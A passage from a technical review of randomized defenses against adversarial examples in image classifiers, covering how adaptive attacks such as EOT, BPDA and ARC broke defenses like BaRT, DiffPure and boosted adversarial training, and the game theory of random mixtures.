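Guneet Dhillon and colleagues instead randomized the network's internal activations. Their defense, stochastic activation pruning, sets some activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. They had tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. With ten samples per step, EOT cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with a budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10% by the strict count.

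Chuan Guo and colleagues tried several transformations, including dropping random pixels and filling them back in, and rebuilding the image from patches of unaltered photographs. They reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under their strongest attack and thought it particularly important that the attacker didn't know the random draw. Some of the transformations have no usable derivative, so averaging alone isn't enough. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore added backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forwards but uses a similar, differentiable function to compute the gradient. When a transformation returns roughly the image it received, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the transformation did nothing. Accuracy fell to 0% under the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues considered.

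None of the three defenses kept any measurable robustness at the perturbation budgets they were claimed to withstand. The same study could not lower the figures claimed for adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

### Too little randomness to need averaging

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the averaging had been necessary. They repeated the attacks with one sample per step and adjusted only the number and size of the steps.

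| Defense | Attack with EOT (steps × samples) | Success | Attack without EOT (steps) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Two other defenses gave similar results, at 98.4% and 96.1%. For random resizing and padding, 200 gradients per image were enough for an attack that Xie and colleagues had thought computationally impossible.

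Gao and colleagues explain that a long attack averages over the randomness because each step uses a new draw. In the one-pixel example, PGD made no progress because the draws were evenly split. If 70% of them had favored brightening, PGD would have brightened the pixel in 70% of its steps and soon reached the limit of the budget. This also changes the explanation for some earlier failures. Stochastic activation pruning had looked robust mainly because its designers tested it with a one-step attack, and an attack with many steps would have exposed it even without explicit averaging at each step.

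EOT starts to help when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of a pixel, and gave an attacker 1,000 gradients per image to make the network output a chosen wrong label. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

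### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Edward Raff and colleagues had already tried much more randomness in 2019. Their defense, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies many randomly chosen transformations to each image in random order, each with a random strength. They claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release the original code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The rebuilt defense had 88.1% accuracy on unaltered images. Under an attack like the one Raff and colleagues used, which combined EOT with BPDA, its accuracy was still 52.3%.

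The attack's weak point was its use of BPDA. For most transformations, it trained a small network to approximate the transformation and used that network's gradient. Each of the network's output pixels could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so the network could not approximate cropping, which moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. Computing the gradient as if every transformation left the image unchanged was cruder but worked better, reducing accuracy to 36.5%. Using the exact gradient wherever one existed reduced it to 25.2%.

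BaRT's designers hadn't justified their choice of transformations, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best defense of this type they could. They took 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each one applied. For each prediction, the defense averaged the network's outputs over several random draws of the transformations. Its accuracy was 89.0% on unaltered Imagenette images and 70.8% under PGD with ordinary EOT. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 6.3%.

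The attack differed from ordinary EOT in three ways. It changed what the attacker averages. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each altered copy of the image and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the network's raw scores for each class, and then raises

$$\max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y$$

where $F_j$ is the average score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. This is the gap between the best wrong class and the right one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, gives almost no gradient on a copy that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so the copies the attacker most needs to change can have the least say in the average. The score gap doesn't fade in this way.

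The attack also gave less weight to gradients that pass through certain blocks of layers and more to gradients that pass through the connections that skip them. Researchers had developed this technique to make adversarial examples transfer better between networks. It suits a random defense because the attacker optimizes the example on some random draws and the defense then classifies it using others.

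The third change was momentum, which combined the current gradient at each step with a running total of earlier ones, so one unusual sample had less influence. Sitawarin and colleagues used six running totals with different memory lengths, so they did not have to tune a single length.

All three changes mattered. Against the attack with momentum alone, the defense kept 23% accuracy, and against the attack with the other two changes but no momentum, it kept 51%. All three lowered the variance between gradient samples. Ordinary EOT's gradient estimates point in the right direction on average, but with ten samples per step they were too noisy for the attack to succeed in a reasonable number of steps.

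The results on CIFAR-10 were less one-sided. The tuned defense kept 33.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT and 29.9% under the stronger attack, compared with 0% for an undefended network. Two adversarially trained networks did better, at 45.3% and 46.9%. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy to 41.3%, still below adversarial training without randomness. On Imagenette, the same combination reached only 8.7%, against 37.1% for ordinary adversarial training. The new attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 during training, which produced weak examples to learn from.

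AutoAttack is a standard bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning. Even when combined with EOT, it left the Imagenette defense looking 85.5% accurate. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, but a randomized defense may misclassify an image on one random draw and classify it correctly on the next.

### Training the network to ignore the randomness

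Heavy transformations make ordinary images hard to recognize too, so designers train the network on transformed images until its answers hardly depend on the transformation. Gao and colleagues point out that this undermines the defense, because if the network gives the same answer whatever the transformation, an attack works as if there were no transformation.

They illustrate this with points on a line. One class centers on −1 and the other on +1, each with a variance of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The attacker can move each point by up to $\epsilon$. The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1, which blurs the points and also shifts them to the right. Retraining moves the dividing line from 0 to 1 to compensate. Putting $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a noise variance of 1 into the paper's formulas gives these percentages:

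| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column. By that measure, noise helps at first, but retraining removes part of the benefit and voting removes the rest. In the last column, noise never raises the total share of points classified correctly under attack. The noisy classifier looks more robust in the middle column because it already gets many of the vulnerable points wrong without an attack, and that column leaves those points out.

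Experiments on Imagenette showed the same trade-off. With up to six BaRT transformations, further training on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Strong Gaussian noise made it almost impossible to force a chosen label on a network that had not been trained to handle it, and that training made such attacks much easier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that random transformations can hinder a black-box attacker who doesn't know them and can send only a few queries.

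### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a more elaborate defense. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other alterations, and passes the stack through one network. Small classifiers read the features at several of the network's layers, and a rule named CrossMax combines their scores so that no single layer or class dominates. Despite its name, this is a random-transformation defense that contains an averaged ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, without adversarial training.

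They also pointed out in its favor that large changes pushing a blank image toward "cat" produced something that looked like a cat, as often happens with truly robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its public code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. They then attacked a version that replaced CrossMax with an average and transferred the resulting adversarial images to the real defense, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%. Using more steps, up to 100 samples per step and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%, and taking the better of two such attacks on each image lowered it to 10.9%. The final figure on CIFAR-100 was 13.6%. They tested only 100 images from each data set,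 so the figures could be off by several points.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation favored the attackers because it ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's perturbation limit from the previous one's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes as large as 160 out of 255, which is 20 times the limit, and noted that some robustness remained when the attack stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and thanked him for finding it. The defense does keep some robustness, but about a sixth of what its own standard test had shown on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

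### Purifying images with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification. It adds enough noise to drown out an attacker's changes, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. Both stages can use fresh random draws. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 8.

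Testing this claim was difficult because an exact gradient has to pass through dozens of runs of the diffusion model, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a numerical method that saves memory but can be inaccurate. Many others used BPDA and computed the gradient as if purification did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this fails because a diffusion model considerably changes even unaltered images, while blurring and JPEG compression leave an image much as it was.

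Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a version of the purification process with fewer, larger denoising steps. They ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples each. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same attack used the memory-saving method and 81.5% with BPDA. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defense, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. AutoAttack was again less effective than PGD with EOT, leaving DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy.

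Later tests found that the original claims were too high, but by different amounts. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and measured 55.96% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% for DiffPure, close to Lee and Kim's result. If the setups match, the lower figures are more informative.

Around 46% is still a real gain for a network without adversarial training, and it is about level with the two adversarially trained networks in Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison. No other defense in this section kept a gain nearly as large. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from randomness.

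Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification usually moves an attacked image further from the original, contrary to the common explanation that it restores the original. But when the random draw is fixed, purification shrinks the differences between similar inputs to about a quarter of their size, so the attacker's change affects the classifier less. Different draws produce very different outputs, which makes it hard for EOT to find a change that works on most of them.

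In Liu and Wei's tests, DiffPure-style purification had 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% with EOT, but only 23.7% when the attacker knew the random draw. They take 23.7% as the defense's true robustness and attribute the higher figures to poor gradients. That conclusion is too strong, because hiding the draw can provide real protection if no single input works against most draws. Weak attacks do explain part of the difference, since Lee and Kim reduced accuracy well below 59.3%. A stronger attack might close more of the gap, but nobody has shown that it would reach 23.7%.

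An attacker who isn't limited to small changes per pixel does better. DiffBreak (2025) makes smooth changes across the image and tries to keep it looking similar to the original to a human viewer. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the 46% figure because DiffBreak isn't held to the same limit on pixel changes. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier and reports that it holds up much better, but this claim still needs independent testing.

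The compute required still makes good testing difficult. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that started from just 64 images and took two days on two A100 processors. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) tested defenses for systems that detect faked speech. It combined EOT with BPDA and computed gradients as if purification left the input unchanged, because the exact calculation was too demanding. It also left out one competing defense because testing it required too much compute. On images, the same shortcut made DiffPure look 35 points more robust than it was under Lee and Kim's attack, so the audio defenses may be weaker than reported.

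## Randomized ensembles of adversarially trained networks, and the attack that broke them

MTDeep chooses among existing networks and defends against a fixed list of attacks. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a much larger game, in which the attacker may make any change within the perturbation budget and the defender may use almost any classifier. They argued that for any one classifier, some random mixture does better, and they trained a pair of networks on this principle. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the pair was 13 percentage points more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network. In 2022 two groups traced the gain to a weakness in the attack used to measure it.

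### Why no pure strategy is stable

The inputs in this game are points that belong to a positive or a negative class, and the defender chooses a boundary between them. The attacker knows the boundary and the true class of each point, and may move each point by up to $\epsilon$. The attacker's score is

$$\text{error rate after the attack} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{share of points moved}$$

where the price $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The price stands for limits such as computing power or the risk of detection. Pinot and colleagues also studied a version where it grows with the distance moved.

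An attacker who is penalized for each move will move a point only if that causes an error. The best attack therefore moves correctly classified points near the boundary across it, and leaves alone points that are too far away to cross or already misclassified.

This leaves a strip just inside the positive side that contains no positive points, only some negative points that the classifier was already mislabelling. The defender would now do better to label the strip negative, but moving the boundary changes which points the attacker can reach, and so changes the best attack. As in matching pennies, one side can always do better by changing its choice. Pinot and colleagues proved that this holds for every classifier, provided both classes can occur anywhere, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. They concluded that adversarial training can never be a perfect defense, because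 the best attack on the trained network will always differ from the one it was trained against.

The proof works only if the attacker incurs a penalty, however small, for moving inputs. Without one, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every point toward the boundary as far as the budget allows, and the defender's best boundary is still the one in the middle. Neither side then has a reason to change. Pinot and colleagues set this equilibrium aside as pathological because the attacker alters many inputs to no effect.

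### The attacker in the theorem

The main theorem builds a mixture from any starting classifier $h_1$. The defender finds the best attack on $h_1$, then finds the classifier $h_2$ that does best on the attacked data. For each input, the mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the attacker's best score is strictly lower against the mixture than against $h_1$ alone.

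This attacker knows both classifiers and $\alpha$, and chooses the best attack on the mixture. The theorem assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize, but randomizing wouldn't help an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities. The more important assumption is that the attacker incurs a penalty for changing pixels. As the penalty $\lambda$ approaches zero, $1-\lambda$ approaches 1 and no value of $\alpha$ is left that satisfies the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual attacker in this field, who can change pixels within the budget without penalty.

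The points on a line from the previous section show the difference, again with classes centered on −1 and +1 and a budget of 0.5. Let $h_1$ divide the line at 0. The best attack clears the positive points out of the strip from 0 to 0.5, and the construction in the proof relabels that strip, so $h_2$ divides the line at 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the attacker's best scores, in percent, are:

| | $h_1$ alone | Mixture |
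|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.5 per moved point | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| Free moves | 30.9 | 31.1 |

Mixing the two classifiers helps when the attacker is penalized for moving points, as the theorem implies, but does slight harm without the penalty. The attacker pushes positive points left and negative points right, and the same push works against both decision boundaries, so hiding which classifier was drawn doesn't help the defender. The mixture's error rate is therefore the average of the two classifiers' error rates, and $h_2$ has the higher one.

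Mixing can also help when the attacker isn't penalized for moving points. Pinot and colleagues draw an example in which an attacker can push eight points over the boundary, and adversarial training reduces the number to seven. With an even mixture, two of the original eight attacks still always work, the other six work half the time, and three other points become exposed to attacks that work half the time. The expected number of successes is therefore 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. Whether mixing helps against such an attacker depends on whether the protection it adds to some points outweighs what it takes from others.

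### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned the construction into a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT). The defender first trains network 1 with ordinary adversarial training. The defender then runs PGD against network 1 on the whole training set and trains network 2 in the normal way on the resulting adversarial examples. Network 2 learns to resist attacks on network 1 but gets no training against attacks on itself. The defender chooses the sampling probabilities by trying different values and keeping the best. Pinot and colleagues settled on 0.8 for network 1 and 0.2 for network 2, while about 0.9 and 0.1 worked best in a later replication on other networks.

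They tested the pair with 100 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Under this attack, the pair was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the pair was only slightly less accurate than the single network, at 80% compared with 83%.

Part of the 13-point gain came from the choice of baseline. Network 1 in the winning pair was a different adversarially trained network from the baseline. It was less accurate on unaltered images, at 77%, but more accurate under attack, at 46%, so adding network 2 gained 9 points. When Pinot and colleagues instead built a pair around the baseline network, which scored 42% under attack, accuracy under attack rose to 52%.

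Pinot and colleagues appeared to test the defense carefully. They used expectation over transformation, computing the average exactly instead of estimating it from samples. At each PGD step they averaged the networks' raw class scores, or logits, and followed the gradient of the loss on that average. Going from 100 steps to 200 made no difference, and a larger perturbation budget brought accuracy down to zero, which they took as proof that the defense was not hiding its gradients.

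But a rough calculation gives cause for doubt. An attacker could ignore network 2 and run PGD on network 1 alone, leaving network 1 with 46% accuracy. Even if network 2 then got every image right, the pair would score

$$0.8 \times 46\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 56.8\%$$

The attack that took both networks into account left 55%, so it had gained almost nothing by knowing about network 2.

Pinot and colleagues also wrote that their theorem ensures the pair is at least as good as network 1. This claim is too strong, because the PGD attacker in their tests incurs no penalty for changing an image, and a network trained on a finite set of adversarial examples only approximates $h_2$. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they acknowledge that BAT comes with no certified accuracy.

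### How an averaged gradient misses

Perdomo and Singer had warned a year earlier that this kind of attack, which targets the average of several classifiers, can be arbitrarily ineffective. An example with two networks and two coordinates shows how.

Suppose the original input is at the origin and both networks classify it correctly. Network 1 errs when the first coordinate exceeds 0.9, and network 2 errs when the second coordinate exceeds 0.9. The defender picks one network at random, each with probability 1/2. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance of up to 1.

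The gradient of network 1's loss points along the first axis, and the gradient of network 2's loss points along the second. The gradients are equally large at the origin, so their average points along the diagonal. The two networks are equally far from error everywhere on the diagonal, so each further step also follows the diagonal. The attack stops at the edge of the budget, at about (0.71, 0.71). Neither coordinate exceeds 0.9, so neither network errs and the defense appears to be 100% accurate. Moving to (1, 0) would have made network 1 err and cut the expected accuracy to 50%.

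A better search for the highest expected loss doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each network's score is its distance from its own boundary and the loss is cross-entropy. The expected loss is 0.60 at (0.71, 0.71) and only 0.54 at (1, 0). The attacker wants the networks to make mistakes, but the expected loss also rises when both get close to a mistake. If the scores changed more steeply, (1, 0) would have the higher loss, but an attack that started at the origin would still follow the diagonal.

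The right attack depends on the budget. Below 0.9, no attack works. Between 0.9 and about 1.27, the attacker can fool either network but not both, and the averaged attack fools neither. Above 1.27, which is the distance to (0.9, 0.9), a single point fools both networks and the diagonal becomes the right direction. A tester who raised the budget would see accuracy fall to zero, as Pinot and colleagues did, and adding more steps would change nothing. Both of their checks would pass, even though the attack caused no errors at the budget that mattered and a better one would have succeeded half the time.

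Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained the general reason in the case of linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. The averaged gradient combines the classifiers' weights, so each step of the attack is identical to a PGD step against a single imaginary classifier with the combined weights. The defender's pool may not contain such a classifier. In the two-coordinate case, the imaginary classifier's boundary is perpendicular to the diagonal.

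The gradients can also cancel. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe two classifiers with exactly opposite weights, so a move that raises the loss of one lowers the loss of the other by the same amount. If the input starts midway between the two boundaries, the averaged gradient is zero and the attack never moves, although a large enough step in either direction would fool one classifier. Several methods for training ensembles deliberately push the networks' gradients apart, which can make a randomized ensemble look more robust simply by making it harder for the averaged attack to find a direction.

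### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC, for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers", which deals with the networks one at a time. For linear classifiers it makes a single pass through the pool:

1. Start with no perturbation and sort the networks by sampling probability, most likely first.
2. For the next network, find the direction of the shortest path to its decision boundary.
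3. Add a step in that direction to the perturbation found so far, and rescale the result to the full size of the budget.
4. Work out the expected accuracy, which is the total probability of the networks that still answer correctly. Keep the new perturbation if the expected accuracy has not risen, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every network has had its turn.

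The length of the step in the third stage needs care, because rescaling shrinks it. If $\delta$ is the perturbation so far and $g$ is the direction of the shortest path, the new candidate is

$$\hat{\delta} = \epsilon\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\lVert \delta + \beta g \rVert}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon - \zeta}\, r + \rho$$

Here $\zeta$ is the distance from the original input to the boundary, $r$ is the remaining distance from the perturbed input, and $\rho$ is a small positive number. With this $\beta$, the candidate always crosses the boundary if the boundary lies within the budget. ARC instead uses a fixed step length for the first network and for any network whose boundary is out of reach.

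In the two-coordinate case with a budget of 1, ARC first moves to (1, 0), which fools network 1 and lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. For network 2, both distances are 0.9, so $\beta$ is slightly more than 1/0.1 × 0.9 = 9. Adding a step of that length along the second axis and rescaling gives about (0.11, 0.99), which fools network 2 but no longer fools network 1. ARC keeps the new point because the expected accuracy has not risen above 50%, which is the lowest any attack can reach at this budget.

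Dbouk and Shanbhag define a minimum standard for attacks, which they call consistency. When all the networks classify an input correctly but some allowed change would fool at least one of them, a consistent attack finds such a change. They proved that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers with two classes and that the averaged attack is not.

A consistent attack can still miss the best adversarial point. With a budget of 1.3 in the same example, one point can fool both networks. ARC moves to (1.3, 0) and then to about (0.52, 1.19), which fools only network 2, so expected accuracy ends at 50%. The averaged attack follows the diagonal to (0.92, 0.92) and reduces accuracy to zero. A careful tester would run both attacks and keep the stronger result for each image.

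Image networks don't have flat boundaries, so the full version of ARC approximates them by treating a network's scores as if they changed at a constant rate around the current image. It estimates the distance to every other class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the size of the gap's gradient, then moves the image toward the nearest one. After going through every network, ARC starts another round from the new image, with 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Checking every class is slow when there are many, but on CIFAR-100, checking only four gave equally good results about 14 times faster. The proof of consistency doesn't extend to this version, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

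### What remained of the gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT pairs and attacked them with both methods. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The single network is network 1 of the pair.

| Data set | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Pair, averaged attack | Pair, ARC |
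|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN | 53.6 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The CIFAR-10 pair used ResNet-20, a small network. The pair's accuracy was 61.1% under the averaged attack but only 40.7% under ARC, below the 45.7% of network 1 alone. Four other network designs showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, and each pair scored 3 to 6 points below its own network 1 under ARC.

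Those comparisons use PGD against the single network and ARC against the pair, which is a little unfair to the pair because ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against one network. When ARC attacks both, the pair's deficit on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 5 points to 1.7, and on SVHN the pair is 3 points ahead. The SVHN result doesn't quite fit Dbouk and Shanbhag's conclusion that the defender's best policy is always to use network 1, but it is only weak evidence for BAT, because a better attack might lower either figure. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, again with ARC against both, the pair did worse than network 1 on all four data sets, by 3 to 6 points.

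The rough calculation from before is even stronger evidence against the averaged attack here. With network 1 drawn about 90% of the time, attacking it alone would leave the CIFAR-10 pair with at most 0.9 × 45.7 + 10 = 51.1% accuracy, while the averaged attack left 61.1%. Dbouk and Shanbhag confirmed in experiments that attacking network 1 alone worked much better than any of the averaged attacks they tried when the defender drew network 1 at least 80% of the time. ARC worked better still.

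Running the averaged attack from ten random starts and keeping the result with the highest expected loss didn't make it stronger. The ensemble's accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 61.1% without restarts. This fits the two-coordinate case, where the point with the highest expected loss fooled neither network.

Network 2 contributes so little because it has no robustness of its own. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% under a direct PGD attack. If an attacker could always fool network 2 without weakening the attack on network 1, the pair's accuracy would be 0.9 × 42.4 = 38.1%. Its accuracy under ARC was within 3 points of that.

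### Diverse networks and independent ones

The averaged attack also gave misleading results for networks trained to differ from one another. DVERGE, a training method from 2020, is designed to give the members of an ensemble different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three publicly available DVERGE networks and chose among them with equal probability. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the others, but failed completely on examples made for itself.

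On those figures, an attack aimed at one network would leave the trio with (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% accuracy. The averaged attack lowered accuracy to 43.4%, about the level of one adversarially trained network. ARC lowered it to 14.9%, so a perturbed image fooled between two and three of the three networks on average. Low transfer between networks meant only that an attack on one rarely fooled the others by accident, and an attacker who targeted all three could usually fool them all. MTDeep's list of attacks did not include this kind of joint perturbation.

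Two other methods for training diverse ensembles, ADP and TRS, also looked more robust under the averaged attack than under ARC, and for TRS the difference was again large.

One kind of randomized ensemble held up better. Dbouk and Shanbhag gave eight copies of ResNet-20 ordinary adversarial training, each from different random starting weights, and chose among them with equal probability. Each network had about 62% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack. Adding networks raised accuracy, even under ARC, but using all eight gained less than 3 percentage points. The averaged attack overestimated the ensemble's robustness only slightly. They recommended that future work on randomized ensembles use this simple design as a baseline.

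### A second break

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, independently broke BAT with a smaller change to the attack. They still used PGD, but averaged the networks' probabilities instead of their logits.

An example with two equally likely networks and two classes shows why this could matter. Network 1 still favors the correct class by 2 points of raw score, while the attack has already made network 2 favor the wrong class by 20. If the attack works on the average of the raw scores, lowering the correct class's margin by a point counts equally in either network, even though network 2 is already fooled. If the scores are first converted to probabilities, network 1 gives the correct class an 88% chance and network 2 gives it almost none. Further changes to network 2 hardly affect the average of these probabilities, so the gradient comes almost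 entirely from network 1, which the attack still has to fool.

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch. The defense draws one network and reports that network's predicted class, so the expected error is an average over predictions. An attack on averaged logits is aimed at a different system. They rebuilt the pair with a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy:

| Test | Accuracy (%) |
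|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 79.1 |
| Attack on averaged logits | 60.7 |
| Attack on network 1 alone | 54.6 |
| Attack on averaged probabilities | 37.4 |

A single network of the same design with standard adversarial training was 45.1% accurate under 20-step PGD. Here too, the attack on averaged logits was less effective than attacking network 1 alone.

The two papers disagree somewhat about what went wrong. Dbouk and Shanbhag found little difference between averaging losses and averaging logits, and regard gradient averaging as the basic flaw. Zhang and colleagues showed that one form of averaging works well enough to break BAT. But averaging probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. In the two-coordinate case, an attack that starts at the origin would still follow the diagonal, because the two networks' probabilities change equally there. The papers tested different networks, so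 their results don't show which attack is stronger.

Zhang and colleagues turned to an averaged ensemble, training the networks one after another and focusing each one's training on the errors of those before it. Five networks trained this way raised accuracy under PGD from 51.8% to 54.1%, while one deeper network with about the same total number of weights reached 52.3%. The gain is small, and the defender has to run all five networks on every input, whereas a randomized ensemble runs only one. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) still presents the randomized ensemble as the alternative that needs less computation, while acknowledging that BAT is broken.

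### How hard the best attack is

Neither ARC nor an attack on the averaged probabilities is certain to find the worst allowed change. Perdomo and Singer proved that finding an optimal attack on a set of linear classifiers is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data. No known method can solve every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a short argument for a similar result. It considers many equally likely linear classifiers whose boundaries all pass through the original input. Each classifier errs if the perturbation points to the wrong side of its boundary, so the attacker wants a single direction that lies on the wrong side of as many boundaries as possible. If we treat each classifier's weights as a data point, with the label built into the point's sign, this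 is the same as finding the straight boundary that puts as many points as possible on one chosen side. That is the problem of training a linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard.

The difficulty of finding the best combination of networks to fool does not really protect a pool of two or three. With two, the attacker can try to fool both and, failing that, settle for the one the defender draws more often. Three networks have seven combinations to try, ten have 1,023 and thirty have more than a billion. Even with a large pool, an attacker can do a lot of damage without finding the best combination. The defender has the same difficulty when testing the system, and an attack that misses the best combination makes the ensemble look more robust than it is.

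## When a random mixture is more robust than its best member

Mixing may still help against an attacker who can change pixels within the budget without penalty, even though BAT failed. Pinot and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this attacker, but later papers do, and they show when drawing a network at random is more robust than always using the best one.

### When both sides may randomize

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* starts with an example on a line. Half of the data is negative and sits at 0. The other half is positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. One classifier, L, labels points to the left of −1/2 positive and all others negative. Its mirror image, R, labels only points to the right of 1/2 positive. Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1. Against L, for example, the attacker moves the negative points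 to −1 and the positive points at −1 to 0, while L misclassifies the points at 1 even without an attack.

Now suppose the defender chooses between L and R by flipping a fair coin. The attacker still wins on every positive point, because both classifiers label 0 as negative. But a negative point moved to −1 fools only L, and one moved to 1 fools only R, so either attack works half the time. The risk falls to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

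An attacker that had to move first would also want to flip a coin. If it always moved the negative points to 1, the defender could switch to L and cut the risk to 1/2. If it moved half of them each way, the risk would be 3/4 whichever of the two classifiers the defender used. The defender can keep the risk at or below 3/4 and the attacker can keep it at or above 3/4, so the value of this game is 3/4.

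The paper proves that the game has a value once both sides may randomize, for any data and any set of neural networks with continuous activation functions. The attacker has a strategy that achieves this value. The defender can get arbitrarily close to it, and can reach it when choosing from a finite pool of networks. An approximate Nash equilibrium therefore always exists.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that randomizing helps, because the value may be no lower than the risk of the best single network. It also takes the set of networks as given and provides no method for training good ones. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks beat one adversarially trained network by little more than 1 percentage point. Training took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training for two networks and twelve times as long for four. The test used a version of PGD adapted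 to mixtures and came before ARC, so the measured gain may be too high.

### Two networks

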